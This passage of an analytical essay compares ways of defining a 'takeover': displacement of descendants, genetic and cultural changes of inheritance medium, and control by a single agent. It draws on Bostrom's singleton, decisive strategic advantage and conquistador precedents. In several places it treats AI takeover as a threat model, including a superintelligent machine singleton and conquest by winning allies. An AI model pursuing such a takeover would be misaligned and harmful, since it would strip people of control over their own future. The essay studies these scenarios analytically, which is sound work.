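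Complete replacement would then be rare, and *Friendliness Factors* gives one reason. Competitors may all survive when each can adapt to a different niche. Bacteria survived the rise of animals this way, and hunters held on longest where crops wouldn't grow. Yudkowsky agreed with all the factors on Hanson's list and added others, including that successful competitors may divide and differentiate, leaving a whole family of winners. Even total displacement therefore doesn't ensure that the winners will be allies. Foxes and rabbits are not, though both belong to the lineage that eliminated all other forms of life.

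The reader who wanted Hanson to look at power instead of fitness had a more basic objection, that descendants were the wrong thing to count. Western Europe is the obvious test. Between 1500 and 2008 its governments came to rule much of the globe and then gave most of it up, and comparing descendants at the two dates shows neither event. It also does not distinguish a people that prospered in freedom from one that grew just as fast under foreign rule. The reader admitted that power is a vague notion, and Hanson's measure has the advantage that one could in principle check it against birth records or DNA. But this makes it a better measure of descent, which is not what most people who fear a takeover are worried about.

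Hanson shifted to a criterion of power when he restated his position in *AI Risk Again*, a 2023 post on Overcoming Bias. He argues there against a scenario in which a single AI venture goes from tiny compared with the world economy to more powerful than everyone else combined. This criterion sets the threshold at half of all power and requires that the winner start small. He objects that history has nothing like it, because in the human, farming and industrial revolutions "large parts of the relevant prior world exploded together". *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply to the post, expresses doubt that we can learn much about what to expect by extrapolating from such eras.

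His description fits his 2008 estimates for farming and industry. It fits humans poorly, because he had written of a few thousand ancestors and of later migrants who almost completely displaced earlier ones. He may use the "relevant" world to mean only the populations that already shared the new abilities. But that would exclude the populations that disappeared, which are the ones a history of displacement should count.

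Hanson's recent work on culture still includes displacement. He wrote in *Overcoming Bias* in October 2026 that civilisations may keep falling and rising indefinitely unless we find ways to drive adaptation other than "mass death and fragmentation". If civilisations do adapt through death and fragmentation, whole societies can keep replacing one another even while techniques pass freely between peoples.

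## Takeover as a change in what is inherited

The inheritance criterion concerns the medium that stores what is passed down, which can change even if no line of descent ends. Counting descendants shows who replaced whom, but not what the survivors passed down or how they stored it.

A. G. Cairns-Smith, a chemist at the University of Glasgow, proposed crystal genes in 1966 in *The origin of life and the nature of the primitive gene*. His 1982 book *Genetic Takeover* explained how organic genes could have replaced them.

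### How one genetic material could replace another

Modern heredity is hard to get started because cells need proteins to copy their DNA and DNA to specify the proteins. RNA, a close chemical relative of DNA, can do some of both jobs, but its building blocks are difficult to make without a living cell. Something simpler may therefore have come first. But each generation has to be able to read what it inherits, or the line dies out. According to The Origin of Life's *Genetic Takeover*, this requirement once seemed to rule out any drastic change, so that only a series of small modifications could connect the first genes with ours.

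Cairns-Smith avoided the problem by supposing that one organism could contain two genetic materials at once. He thought the older one was clay. A clay crystal grows in layers, and each layer tends to copy the defects of the layer beneath it. Frozen Evolution's *Organisms may have originally been based on an entirely different principle* describes how selection could act on such crystals. Some defect patterns make a clay grow faster, while others make it dry out and crumble into dust, which the wind carries to new places where clay can form.

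Suppose that one pattern also helps to form an organic molecule that coats and protects the crystal. The pattern spreads because of this coating. At this stage the molecule is only a product, like a snail's shell. Then a version of the molecule appears that helps to make more molecules like itself, and some of them travel with each fragment that breaks off the crystal. The organism now has two lines of inheritance. It doesn't yet depend on the newer one, so errors there are rarely fatal and selection can act on many variants.

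The organic molecules gradually take on more functions. They might begin as a better coating and later speed up the reactions that the clay used to speed up. For a long time the organism needs both materials. Eventually the molecules can do everything the clay does, and an organism that loses its clay survives. Its descendants have entirely organic genes, although every one of their ancestors had viable parents.

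Nothing translates the clay's pattern into the new material. The Origin of Life argues that the clay organisms still helped organic genes get started, by making an otherwise very unlikely molecule common, and were later no longer needed. Some information also crosses indirectly, because an organic part that replaces a mineral part has to do the same job. If the mineral part held water, for example, the organic part has to hold water too. Replacing the parts one by one therefore preserves much of what the organism does, even though the clay's pattern is never copied.

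The new material could also arise outside the old organisms, perhaps from their waste, and build bodies of its own. The Origin of Life treats this as a second type of genetic takeover, with more potential for conflict and less for passing on information. The boundary between the two types is vague because the effects of an organism's genes often extend beyond its skin, as with a spider's web. But the difference matters to the old organisms, because in the first type their descendants change material, while in the second they may have no descendants.

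### The evidence for clay and for RNA

Clays might have helped life begin without being genes. *Clays and the Origin of Life* (Kloprogge and Hartman, 2022) reviews experiments on both possible roles. Clays have charged surfaces and water-filled gaps between their layers, which let them gather organic molecules and help those molecules react. Cairns-Smith's idea that clays were genes requires much more, because the crystals would have to pass on their defects accurately enough for selection to improve them.

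In 2007 the chemist Bart Kahr and colleagues tested this ability in crystals of an organic salt. They split crystals, grew new ones from the pieces and compared the defects. The new crystals reproduced the original defects but added too many others to keep a useful pattern intact. The salt wasn't a clay, so the result doesn't refute Cairns-Smith, but nobody has shown that clay crystals copy defects more accurately over many generations.

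Biochemists considered the hypothesis seriously, but it has not achieved wide acceptance, according to Darling's *Cairns-Smith, Alexander Graham (1931–2016)*. The physicist Paul Davies, quoted in The Origin of Life's *A. G. Cairns-Smith*, found very little experimental evidence for it but thought the principle of genetic takeover sound. His verdict seems fair, since the mechanism could work with other materials even if clay was never alive.

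The case for an RNA stage before DNA is much stronger, though also indirect. RNA can store a sequence, as DNA does, and some RNA molecules also speed up chemical reactions, as proteins do, so one kind of molecule could have done both jobs. Modern cells also contain what look like relics of such a time. In the ribosome, the machine that assembles proteins, RNA rather than protein links the amino acids. Cells make the building blocks of DNA by modifying those of RNA, as one would expect if RNA came first. Several of the small helper molecules that enzymes use contain pieces of RNA that have no obvious function there.

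None of this shows what came before RNA, if anything did, or how the switch to DNA took place. Waring and Wood, in *Cultural inheritance is driving a major transition in human evolution*, call this switch the best-studied change of inheritance system and think the most likely reason it became permanent is that DNA is more stable. Each sugar in RNA has an extra oxygen atom, which makes the chain more likely to break. An organism with DNA genes could therefore keep a longer set of instructions intact.

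### An upgrade or a takeover?

Two people argued about genetic takeovers in an online discussion of what might become of humans in a world of intelligent machines. The pessimist said that nothing, not even a bacterium, survives from before the last one. The optimist took the last one to be the switch from RNA to DNA, and replied that plenty survives from it and that only the "mythical" change from clay to flesh left no trace. The pessimist had meant a change before RNA, and said that whether RNA to DNA was a takeover at all depends on whether an "upgrade" counts as one.

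The chemistry supports calling the switch from RNA to DNA an "upgrade". The two molecules use nearly the same four-letter alphabet, and an enzyme can copy a sequence from one into the other letter by letter, as happens whenever HIV infects a cell. An organism that switched to DNA could therefore keep its genes. A pattern of defects in clay had no corresponding RNA sequence, so no enzyme could have copied it into RNA.

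DNA replaced RNA as the long-term store of genetic information in cells, but RNA still carries messages from DNA to the ribosome, and many viruses have only RNA genes. This takeover is incomplete by Cairns-Smith's standard, which requires the original material to drop out.

The change from RNA to DNA meets the inheritance criterion if a new medium only has to take over the storage of hereditary information. If the old information must also disappear with the old medium, there is no good evidence that any takeover has happened, since the change from RNA to DNA no longer counts. Most of the other materials that chemists propose as forerunners of RNA wouldn't provide an example either. TNA, for instance, has a simpler sugar than RNA but can pair with it, so a sequence could have passed from TNA to RNA.

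The looser reading fits the definition better, but it makes "takeover" much less alarming, because changes of medium could become routine. The Origin of Life predicts that machines able to read one medium and write another will make future changes easier and more common. Organisms might move their genes to a faster medium when they need quick access, or relatives in different environments might each use whatever material is easiest to obtain there.

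The optimist also argued that a small change in the chemistry of genes mattered less than a change in what genes did. RNA had once been both the gene and the tool. When proteins arrived, genes became instructions for building tools out of something else, and nearly everything we recognise as an organism followed. The pessimist accepted that this might be highly significant but called it a phenotypic takeover, one of bodies and behaviour, because a genetic takeover ought to mean that genes replace other genes.

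The pessimist is right about the term. Tyler's example from technology helps to separate the two. Typewriters replaced pens but descend from other machines and owe very little to pen design. Yet a typist can copy a handwritten letter without changing a word, so the old message survives in the new instrument. By the inheritance criterion, a change of body plan or body chemistry is a takeover only if the storage medium also changes, however much it alters the living world. Someone who finds that absurd probably cares more about bodies than about inheritance, and should use a different criterion.

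*Debunking The Revolutionary Phenotype* (2019) objects to the dramatic language often used to describe these events. The book under review describes RNA organisms that "casually decide to fabricate" DNA and then lose control of it. The reviewer points out that nobody decided anything, and that the new form of life evolved from the old one by mutation and selection. The RNA organisms that first used DNA benefited from it. Any losers were neighbours that kept using RNA and lost to these relatives.

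### Culture as a second medium

The roboticist Hans Moravec thought that another takeover had already begun. He made the case in his 1988 book *Mind Children* and in *Human Culture: A Genetic Takeover Underway* (Moravec, 1989). Humans inherit genes, but also a growing body of knowledge kept in brains, libraries and computers. For now this knowledge depends on people. Moravec argued that once machines can maintain, build and improve themselves, they could carry on the culture "without us, and without the genes that built us".

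The comparison with Cairns-Smith is closer than it first appears. Genes built brains, and once people began to imitate and teach one another, what brains held became heritable, so a product of the first system of inheritance became a second one. Each now depends on the other, since most of a human population would starve without culture, and culture needs humans to continue.

Tyler calls the expected outcome a "memetic takeover" and retells human history as a series of steps towards it. Bigger brains could hold more memes, farming multiplied the people who held them, writing kept memes from changing in memory, and printing made copying faster. Most memes still need a person's consent before anyone copies them, and machines could remove this remaining bottleneck. The history is suggestive but easy to fit to the facts afterwards, because people had their own good reasons to want food, records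 and books.

He also argues that DNA is a poor medium. Organisms have no easy way to write to it, and a reader can't jump to a chosen place as on a disk. The Origin of Life adds that reading a single human genome took years. This last complaint is out of date. Laboratories can now read a genome in a day and edit chosen genes in living cells, so the technology that was supposed to make DNA obsolete has also made it more useful.

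A harder problem for Moravec and Tyler is that culture has mostly taken on new functions and left DNA with the old ones, such as directing how an embryo grows a kidney. But culture has taken over some old functions in part. Clothes do some of the work of fur, and cooking does some of the work of teeth and guts. In a series of posts that includes *Holocene extinction and memetic takeover* (2015), Tyler calls such cases "memetic assimilation", in which learned behaviour takes over from a genetic trait. He also describes the reverse, in which genes adapt to a learned practice, as human genes have adapted to eating cooked food.

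Waring and Wood offer a way to measure how far the shift has gone. They start from a standard equation for how fast selection changes a trait:

ΔZ = h²S / G

Here h² is the inherited share of the differences between individuals, S is the strength of selection, and G is the length of a generation. For genes, G is about 25 years. For culture, it is the time between learning something and passing it on, which may be a year or as little as an afternoon. All else equal, a practice passed on after a year changes 25 times as fast as a genetic trait. Waring and Wood think h² and S are often higher for culture too, because teachers correct mistakes and learners choose whom to copy.

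They then propose an index of progress. If culture explains a share C of the differences in a trait and genes explain a share G (a different G from the one above), the index is C/(C + G). If culture explains 20% and genes explain 30%, the index is 0.4. A completed transition would bring it to 1, but they don't believe humans have reached this point. McCall reports that they speculate genes will end up as "secondary structures" that hold biological blueprints but are ultimately governed by culture.

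The index is useful for comparing influences on behaviour, but it can't show that genes have become dispensable. Genes explain almost none of the variation in how many lungs people have, because nearly everyone has two, but nobody could grow a lung without genes. A society might score close to 1 on many traits and still die out within a lifetime if its DNA stopped working. Waring and Wood's "secondary" genes would still be indispensable in this way, so their transition is a change in what drives evolution rather than a genetic takeover in Cairns-Smith's sense.

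### Blackmore's successive replicators

In *Dangerous Memes; or, What the Pandorans let loose*, the psychologist Susan Blackmore (2010) describes replicators that accumulate rather than replace one another. She calls genes the first replicator. Genes built animals, and one species of animal became able to imitate, which made it the copying machinery for a second replicator, memes. Memes then led people to build printing presses, computers and networks. If these machines come to copy, vary and select information without human help, she counts that information as a third replicator.

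She calls each arrival a danger point because a replicator spreads whenever conditions allow, regardless of its effect on its surroundings. She lists six ways the third arrival could turn out. The last column below shows how the inheritance criterion applies to each.

| Outcome | What still replicates | Has the medium changed? |
|---|---|---|
| The third replicator destroys all life and itself | Nothing | No, everything is extinct |
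| Humans and their culture die, but other life survives | Genes | No |
| Machine-copied information outlasts all other life | The third replicator | Yes, completely |
| All three persist together | Genes, memes and the third replicator | No, there are more media |
| Machines and people merge | Genes and a combined cultural and machine replicator | In part |
| A fourth replicator emerges | Unknown | Unknown |

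Ordinary culture does not survive on its own in any of the specified outcomes. It can die with its hosts, live with them or merge with something else. A complete takeover requires another system that can copy itself without people, as Moravec also assumed.

More controversially, Blackmore argues that memes burdened early humans with large brains that used a lot of energy and made childbirth dangerous. In her view, language began as a parasite and only later became useful. Most researchers instead think that language and large brains spread because they helped early humans survive and reproduce.

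Blackmore (2018), in *Gene and Meme*, cites experiments on imitation to support her view. A demonstrator opens a box containing a reward, using both necessary and pointless actions. When the box is transparent and anyone can see which actions matter, chimpanzees skip the pointless ones but children still copy them. In a separate study, none of 46 bonobos copied actions that had no effect. A useless or harmful meme would need indiscriminate copying like the children's to spread.

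Copying every step may also be a good rule for a child who can't yet tell which steps matter. Some Amazonian peoples spend days scraping, soaking and cooking bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. A cook who left out the steps that seemed pointless might slowly poison her family. The experiments therefore show that people will copy useless actions, but not that the habit has left them with fewer descendants overall.

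### Spreading at the genes' expense

A gene's "interest" is shorthand for its carriers leaving many descendants. Celibate priests are the usual example of culture working against that interest. In *Subfields of genetics* (2013) and other posts, Tyler calls such cases "memetic hijacking" and compares them with parasites that sterilise their hosts and use the resources that would have gone into offspring.

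Some arithmetic shows how such a variant can spread. Take a population of steady size, and suppose that people with a certain belief have 20% fewer children than average, all of whom grow up to share it. Without converts, the believers' numbers would shrink by a fifth every generation. If every ten believers also convert three outsiders, the numbers grow by a tenth instead:

0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1

The growth can't last, because the supply of outsiders runs out. If everyone comes to hold the belief, the whole population shrinks by a fifth each generation, falling to about a tenth of its original size after ten generations.

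Blackmore draws on the study of disease. A parasite that passes from parent to child does badly if it prevents its host from having children, whereas one that passes between strangers can do more harm and still spread. She suggests that early humans learned mostly within families and that we now learn increasingly from our peers, so harmful variants face less resistance than they once did.

Falling birth rates are the most important test of the idea that behaviour simply tracks genetic advantage. Women worldwide had about five children on average in the early 1960s and now have a little over two. South Korea's rate has been below one since 2018. At one child per woman, each generation is about half the size of the last. The fall has been fastest in places where people are richer and healthier than their grandparents and could feed more children. This is hard to explain if the idea is right.

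Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who helped found the mathematical study of cultural evolution, explain the spread of small families without treating ideas as parasites. Teachers, managers and officials have a lot of influence over what others learn. People who put off having children are more likely to get these positions, and others then imitate them. Small families can become the norm this way even though people who have them leave fewer descendants. Economists would add that schooling and housing are expensive and most children now survive, so some couples would have fewer children even if they had nobody to imitate.

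On either account, genes have not kept people behaving in ways that spread those genes over the past two or three generations. Whether they can do so in the long run is an old dispute. Charles Lumsden and E. O. Wilson wrote in 1981 that natural selection keeps culture "on a leash". A more recent paper, which *Holocene extinction and memetic takeover* quotes, argues that if people learn things that reduce their number of descendants, selection will favour genes that make them choosier about what they learn, so culture can never become completely independent of genes.

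Tyler replied, correctly, that selection against an outcome doesn't prevent it. Selection presumably acted against the extinction of the dodo too, and introduced diseases probably wiped out many of Hawaii's native birds even though any gene for resistance would have been a great advantage. But he also recognises that parasites are most likely to eliminate a host when they can live in other species, a condition his Hawaiian example meets. Culture can live only in humans until machines can sustain it, so a variant that eliminated humanity before then would also eliminate itself.

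Birth rates could also recover without any change in genes. The Amish have large families, keep most of their children in the community and double in number about every twenty years. If that continued for long enough, a cultural variant that favours large families would replace one that favours small ones, mainly by passing from parents to children. Low birth rates are therefore good evidence that culture can work against genes, but poor evidence of a takeover under the inheritance criterion. Every child still inherits DNA, and a population that stopped having children would lose both its genes and its culture.

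### How practices spread between groups

Boyd and Richerson deny that cultural variants are replicators. A gene passes from parent to child as a copied molecule, but a person who learns a recipe has to work out how to make the dish by watching the cook, and the result often differs from the original. A tradition can still last without accurate copying. If each newcomer adopts the most common of twenty versions in the village, individual mistakes tend to disappear and the village recipe stays much the same. Blackmore objects that a replicator doesn't have to be perfect, since perfect copying would leave no variation for selection to act on. The disagreement is partly over the word "replicator", but it also bears on the inheritance criterion, since culture can be a medium of inheritance without consisting of gene-like units.

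The two sides differ more over who benefits from culture. Boyd and Richerson see the ability to learn from others as an adaptation that benefits human genes on average, although people also pick up some harmful variants. Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2003), in *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation*, argue that competition between groups with different norms helped large-scale cooperation evolve. A norm of fighting for one's neighbours may harm the individual but help the group defeat others that lack it.

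Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995), in *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?*, asked how fast this process could work. They used anthropologists' accounts of warfare in five regions of New Guinea to estimate how often whole groups disappeared. Among the Mae Enga, 5 of 14 groups disappeared in 50 years, or about 18% per 25-year generation. The highest regional estimate was about 31%, and most were below 20%.

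Suppose about 18% of the groups without some useful custom disappear each generation, groups with the custom never disappear, and a group chosen at random from all the survivors fills each gap. The custom would then take about 22 generations, or 560 years, to spread from 10% of the groups to 90%. If 10% disappeared each generation instead, it would take over 1,000 years. Soltis and colleagues concluded that a custom would need at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread this way. Real cases would take longer, since groups also disappear for reasons unrelated to their customs.

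Groups replace one another fast enough to matter over the history of farming and states, but far too slowly to explain customs that spread within decades. Small families became normal across much of the world in under a century, so they must have spread mainly because people changed their behaviour, not because groups with small families replaced the rest.

When a group in New Guinea disappeared, its members had usually scattered after a defeat, rather than died, and taken refuge with relatives and friends in other groups, whose customs they or their children could adopt. The defeated group's customs might vanish while most of its people, and nearly all of its genes, survived, so counting descendants would barely reveal the change.

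### When a variant displaces people

Hanson's point about the spread of information applies to cultural variants in general. A variant displaces people only to the extent that outsiders can't adopt it or aren't allowed to. Most variants spread partly by adoption and partly by displacement, as farming did. The people without the variant lose out, and the winners still have human bodies and genes.

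For culture to take over completely, something other than human bodies would have to store cultural information, copy it, and make whatever is needed to keep copying it. Libraries and data centres already store vast amounts of culture, but people still build, power and repair them. So DNA no longer has a near-monopoly on detailed inheritance, but it is still part of every human lineage.

A variant can also reduce the number of its own carriers, but then it needs a steady supply of new ones. The Shakers, a celibate American sect, grew to several thousand in the nineteenth century through converts and adopted orphans. When recruits became scarce, the sect dwindled to a handful of people. Shaker furniture designs have spread much more successfully, because copying them doesn't require celibacy.

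## Takeover as control by an agent

By the control criterion, no takeover has happened until someone is in charge. The spread of genes, crops or recipes across a continent doesn't qualify if nobody is directing it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the strictest account of what being in charge involves. He introduced the word *singleton* for a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), he gives this agency two main powers. It can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

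### What a singleton requires

The single decision-maker can be a group or a machine as well as one person. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart. He also includes a world in which all advanced cultures have come to hold the same values, or in which everyone follows a moral code that rewards its followers. These last two are harder to call agents. If an asteroid were approaching, a republic could vote to deflect it and raise a tax, but people who merely shared values would still have to decide who would build the rocket. Bostrom says all singletons can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races that leave every country worse off. By that test, shared values are enough only if people also have some way of acting on them together.

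Effective control doesn't have to be total. A singleton could contain many people pursuing their own goals, as a liberal democracy does, and a government still governs even if it doesn't stop every burglary. A province with its own army affects who is in charge, while a mountain village that avoids its taxes does not.

The power to prevent threats is much harder to get. By 1810 Kamehameha I ruled all the Hawaiian Islands without a rival, but his successors couldn't keep out foreign powers. In 1893 a group of mostly American and European residents overthrew the monarchy while American marines stood by, and the United States annexed the islands five years later. Bostrom applies the same reasoning to the whole planet when he says that a world government would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or alien civilisations were within reach of Earth.

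Groups are particularly vulnerable to threats from inside. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, a magazine adaptation of a chapter from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes a movement in which 60% of the members could shut out the other 40%. Nothing then stops a faction of the winners from doing the same to the rest. If a bare majority wins each time, a ruling group of 60 shrinks to 31, then 16, then 9, and soon to two people who don't trust each other. Members who foresee this have a good reason not to shut anyone out in the first place. "Agents acting together" can therefore hold power securely only if something keeps them together after they have won.

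Bostrom writes that a singleton "might be perpetually stable", so he doesn't make permanence part of the definition. His conditions come close to requiring it, though, because a regime that could prevent any threat would end only through its own choice or mistake. He considers this a serious danger. When a single state ruins its economy, its people can emigrate and its neighbours can overtake it or serve as a better example, but none of this would be possible under a bad singleton.

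How long control must last to count as a takeover depends on why we are asking. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi points out that a world government could last a million years and still cover only a tiny fraction of the time that Earth will support life. If a billion years remain, the fraction is 0.1 percent. Such a government might have little effect on the long-run future, but forty thousand generations would have lived under it, and it would be odd to say that nobody had taken over. It is sensible to require that a ruler be able to hold power against the challengers who exist, and to state separately how long the rule lasts.

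### Having the power and using it

*Superintelligence* defines an agent's *decisive strategic advantage* as technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". In *Superintelligence 7*, her notes for an online reading group on the book, Katja Grace (2014) separates the question of whether a project will gain this advantage from whether the project will use it to form a singleton.

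The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, and people at the time discussed two ways of exploiting this. One was to threaten the Soviet Union with a nuclear attack, and to attack if necessary, before it could build a bomb of its own. According to Dialogue Review, supporters of such a war included the mathematician John von Neumann and, at times, the philosopher Bertrand Russell. The other was the Baruch plan of 1946, under which an international agency would have taken over nuclear technology and no permanent member of the UN Security Council could have vetoed punishment for violations. Stalin rejected it because he expected the West to outvote him. The United States then neither attacked nor found another route to world government.

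The United States may never have had a decisive advantage to use. One reader in Grace's group thought it could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities and quickly building more bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had lost much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942 and recovered. Losing a few cities, this reader argued, might only have provoked it to overrun the rest of Europe. The second reader has the better case, at least for the early years, since the Americans had only about nine bombs in mid-1946. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that domination may be much harder than destruction, because the winner may also have to be safe from later attacks.

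War is not the only possible route. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* examines whether the country that leads in AI could gain a decisive advantage through economic growth alone, without aggression. Countries that grow at the same steady rate keep their relative sizes, but this changes if growth speeds up as an economy gets bigger. As a simple model, suppose that a country's growth rate is proportional to its output, Y:

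dY/dt = kY²

If the leader starts with twice the output of its only rival, then by the time the leader's output has grown a hundredfold, the rival's has not quite doubled, and the leader produces 99% of the total. The model assumes that the rival can't catch up by copying. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* describes disagreement about whether rivals would wear down the lead by imitating the leader, or the leader could turn its lead into a lasting limit on what rivals can do. A large share of output also does not guarantee safety from attack, and Forethought sets aside whether other countries would intervene by force.

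The control criterion requires an agent that can pursue goals once it has power, but in principle the agent could gain that power without planning to. If a plague killed everyone outside Iceland, the Icelandic government would control the world. Forethought's newsletter concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest of the world only if it tried hard to, so a country is unlikely to gain this kind of advantage by accident, though it might be trying to become rich rather than to rule.

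Power divided among many holders does not amount to a takeover, however large the total. Grace observes that all the copies of an AI program might together be far more capable than the rest of humanity and still have no strategic advantage, because different owners use them for different ends.

### A quiet queen, a hegemon and a world republic

Bostrom suggests that a machine singleton might be almost undetectable in daily life and merely enforce a few background conditions. It could resemble a queen who commands the only army on Earth but has never given it an order. Every country passes its own laws, and most people have forgotten that she exists, but if anyone raised a second army, she would disband it within a day.

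The queen does control the world, because it is already settled that others will obey her where it matters, whereas the United States in 1946 would have had to fight for that obedience. Her control can go unused for centuries, but she has to be willing to use it. If she would never send out the army, a rival could raise its own, and she would soon lose the ability to stop one.

Suppose that instead of the queen there is a *hegemon*, a state strong enough to lead others without governing them, and that it can impose sanctions that cost any country 5% of its income. Other countries will give way on matters worth less to them than that, such as a shipping rule, and defy it on matters worth more, such as whether to keep an army. Getting its way on many small questions gives the hegemon a great deal of influence, but it would be misleading to call this a takeover, because the hegemon doesn't get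 its way on the major questions that Bostrom's definition is about. It may not be able to enforce even the small ones if thirty countries defy it together, since sanctions also reduce its own trade.

In the third case, every country votes to join a world republic with elections, one army and no right to leave. This satisfies Bostrom's definition of a singleton but may not be a takeover. If members could leave, any large one could become a rival, and the republic would not be a singleton. The control criterion requires someone to hold power over everyone else, and if all adults share power equally there is no "everyone else". Assadi finds it much easier to imagine nearly all countries joining voluntarily than all of them, and expects that an actual world government would probably combine consent with force. For the countries forced to join, it would be a takeover. "Singleton" therefore describes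 only an arrangement, whereas "takeover" also depends on how the arrangement came about and who lost by it. A voluntary transfer of power to AI systems would raise the same difficulty.

### Empires and hegemonies

No historical power has met all of Bostrom's conditions for the whole world, and the largest powers failed for different reasons. The shares below are approximate, and the land shares exclude Antarctica.

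| Power | Land | People | Output | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mongol Empire, about 1300 | 18% | A quarter | Unknown | One ruler whom all its parts obeyed |
| British Empire, about 1920 | 26% | A quarter | A fifth | Control over rival powers and, increasingly, its own dominions |
| European states and their colonies, 1914 | 60% | More than half | More than half | Any common decision-maker |
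| United States, 1950 | 7% | 6% | 27% | The power to stop a nuclear rival |
| United States, 1991 | 7% | 5% | A quarter | The power to disarm other nuclear states |

The Mongols held the most territory only after they had stopped being one power. A war of succession broke out in 1260, and by the time Kublai Khan finished conquering southern China in 1279, the western khans were ruling independently. The empire failed because it couldn't control threats from within the ruling family. A commenter on a talk about conquest estimates that large premodern empires tended to reach about 60 million people, and that the Mongols reached about 110 million and then split within a generation. The commenter gives no source for these figures, but the split is well established.

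Britain governed about as large a share of the world's people, and did so from one capital. Yet in 1922, when the British government asked the dominions for troops in a confrontation with Turkey, Canada declined to commit any without a vote of its parliament. Russia, Japan and the United States took no orders from Britain.

By 1914, Europeans controlled around 60% of the world's land, far more than any single empire has held. Historians often give the figure as 84%, but that includes former colonies, such as the United States and Brazil, that had governed themselves for generations. Collectively, Europeans came closer to taking over the world than any other group in history, but they were not an agent. In August 1914, the main colonial powers went to war with one another, using soldiers from their colonies. Similarly, humans as a species have enormous power over other animals, although nobody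 decides for the species.

The American cases are closer to the hegemon with its sanctions. In the late 1940s the United States had the atomic bomb, the strongest navy and more than a quarter of world output, but the Soviet Union kept its hold on Eastern Europe and tested its own bomb in 1949. After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, no other state came close to American military power. India and Pakistan still tested nuclear weapons in 1998, as did North Korea in 2006, despite American opposition. All three faced sanctions but kept their weapons. Assadi points out that a coalition with 5% of world output might have considerable leverage over one with 95% if it had nuclear weapons. A majority of the world's resources is therefore not always enough for control.

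### Small forces and large empires

It may not be necessary either. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo describes three early sixteenth-century cases in which a few hundred or a thousand Europeans apparently defeated states many thousands of times their size.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. He took the Aztec emperor hostage in his own palace, defeated a larger Spanish force that had come to arrest him, lost the capital in an uprising, and retook it in 1521. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a civil war and an epidemic, then invited the emperor to a meeting and captured him there. Afonso de Albuquerque set out to seize the ports that controlled trade in the Indian Ocean. He had around a thousand Portuguese soldiers in most of his battles, and his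 opponents sometimes had more cannons than he did.

Kokotajlo thinks technology explains only part of this. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his weapons, trained them and left. He guesses that the invaders also had better strategy and diplomacy, because they had experience conquering strangers, while their victims had no experience meeting strangers. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk from the same year, he calls military takeover "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". People obey a would-be ruler partly because they expect others to, so each victory brings in allies for the next battle, and a conqueror never has to be stronger than all opponents at once.

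Historians first object that Spaniards made up only a small part of the conquering force. Kokotajlo puts the army in the final assault on the Aztec capital at about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 native allies, which makes the Spaniards about 1% of it at most. The historian Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* attacks the popular story, and Publishers Weekly's review summarises his account of the conquest as "in many respects a civil war between natives". Restall has since renamed it "the Spanish-Aztec War", which The New York Review of Books credits with giving the losers an active part. A review in Times Higher Education, *Heroics of social climbing cowboys* (2004), complained that earlier historians had already dissected much of what Restall was attacking.

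Kokotajlo accepts that the allies were crucial, and in his view winning them over was how the conquerors won. But the objection does change the answer to who took over and when. The victor in 1521 was a coalition, mostly of people from Tlaxcala and other cities that resented Aztec rule. The Spanish took over from their allies later, when they broke their treaties with them.

Spanish control was also much less complete than the dates suggest. Restall calls the belief that the Americas were under Spanish rule within a few years "the Myth of Completion". Commenters on Kokotajlo's talk add that the Spaniards at first spoke none of the local languages, left local rulers in place and collected tribute through existing systems, so in some areas one empire had only replaced another at the top. In Peru, the puppet emperor Manco Inca rebelled and destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements, and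 Spain did not fully dominate the region until 1572, forty years after Pizarro arrived.

A further objection is that disease helped the conquerors. Smallpox killed a large part of Mexico's population during the war, and readers persuaded Kokotajlo to limit his conclusion to "times of chaos & disruption". He withdrew the limit after reading three long histories. His main reason for discounting disease is that it played no part in Afonso's success. But Afonso gained the least of the three, taking ports rather than empires. Kokotajlo is also mistaken that Afonso had completed his plan by 1513. Afonso's attack on Aden, which guards the entrance to the Red Sea, failed that year, and he didn't secure Hormuz until 1515. Because Afonso never governed a large population, his success without an epidemic can't show that Cortés and Pizarro would have succeeded without one.

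*Myths of military revolution*, an article on European expansion, attributes the Europeans' early successes to local allies and especially to their deference to powerful non-Western states. This fits the Portuguese in Asia better than Cortés, who was not deferential for long. The Asian Review of Books' review of J. C. Sharman's *Empires of the Weak* says that large-scale imperial control came late and "didn't last very long". It also says that small bands of semi-private adventurers, rather than large state armies, carried out the expansion, which supports Kokotajlo on that point.

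None of the three men kept what he had won. The Spanish crown removed Cortés as governor of Mexico in 1526, rival Spaniards murdered Pizarro in 1541, and the Portuguese king replaced Afonso in 1515. A few hundred people can evidently bring down an empire under the right conditions, but it is less clear from these cases whether they can rule one, because larger and older powers at home ended up in control. The conquests were therefore regional takeovers mostly by Spain and Portugal rather than by the three men.

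A commenter on Kokotajlo's talk asked why, if each conquest makes the next one easier, nobody has ever ruled the whole world. Kokotajlo answered that a growing empire faces longer distances and more languages, and that its members have less reason to stick together as their enemies become weaker and more remote. Faster communication has made distance less of an obstacle, but it has done less to keep an empire's members united.

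### If nobody controls the world

Assadi questions whether humanity is collectively in charge of the world, even if no takeover has happened yet. He describes the possibility of an "evolutionary future", in which competition moves the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen, and he thinks some of the most important changes in the past happened this way.

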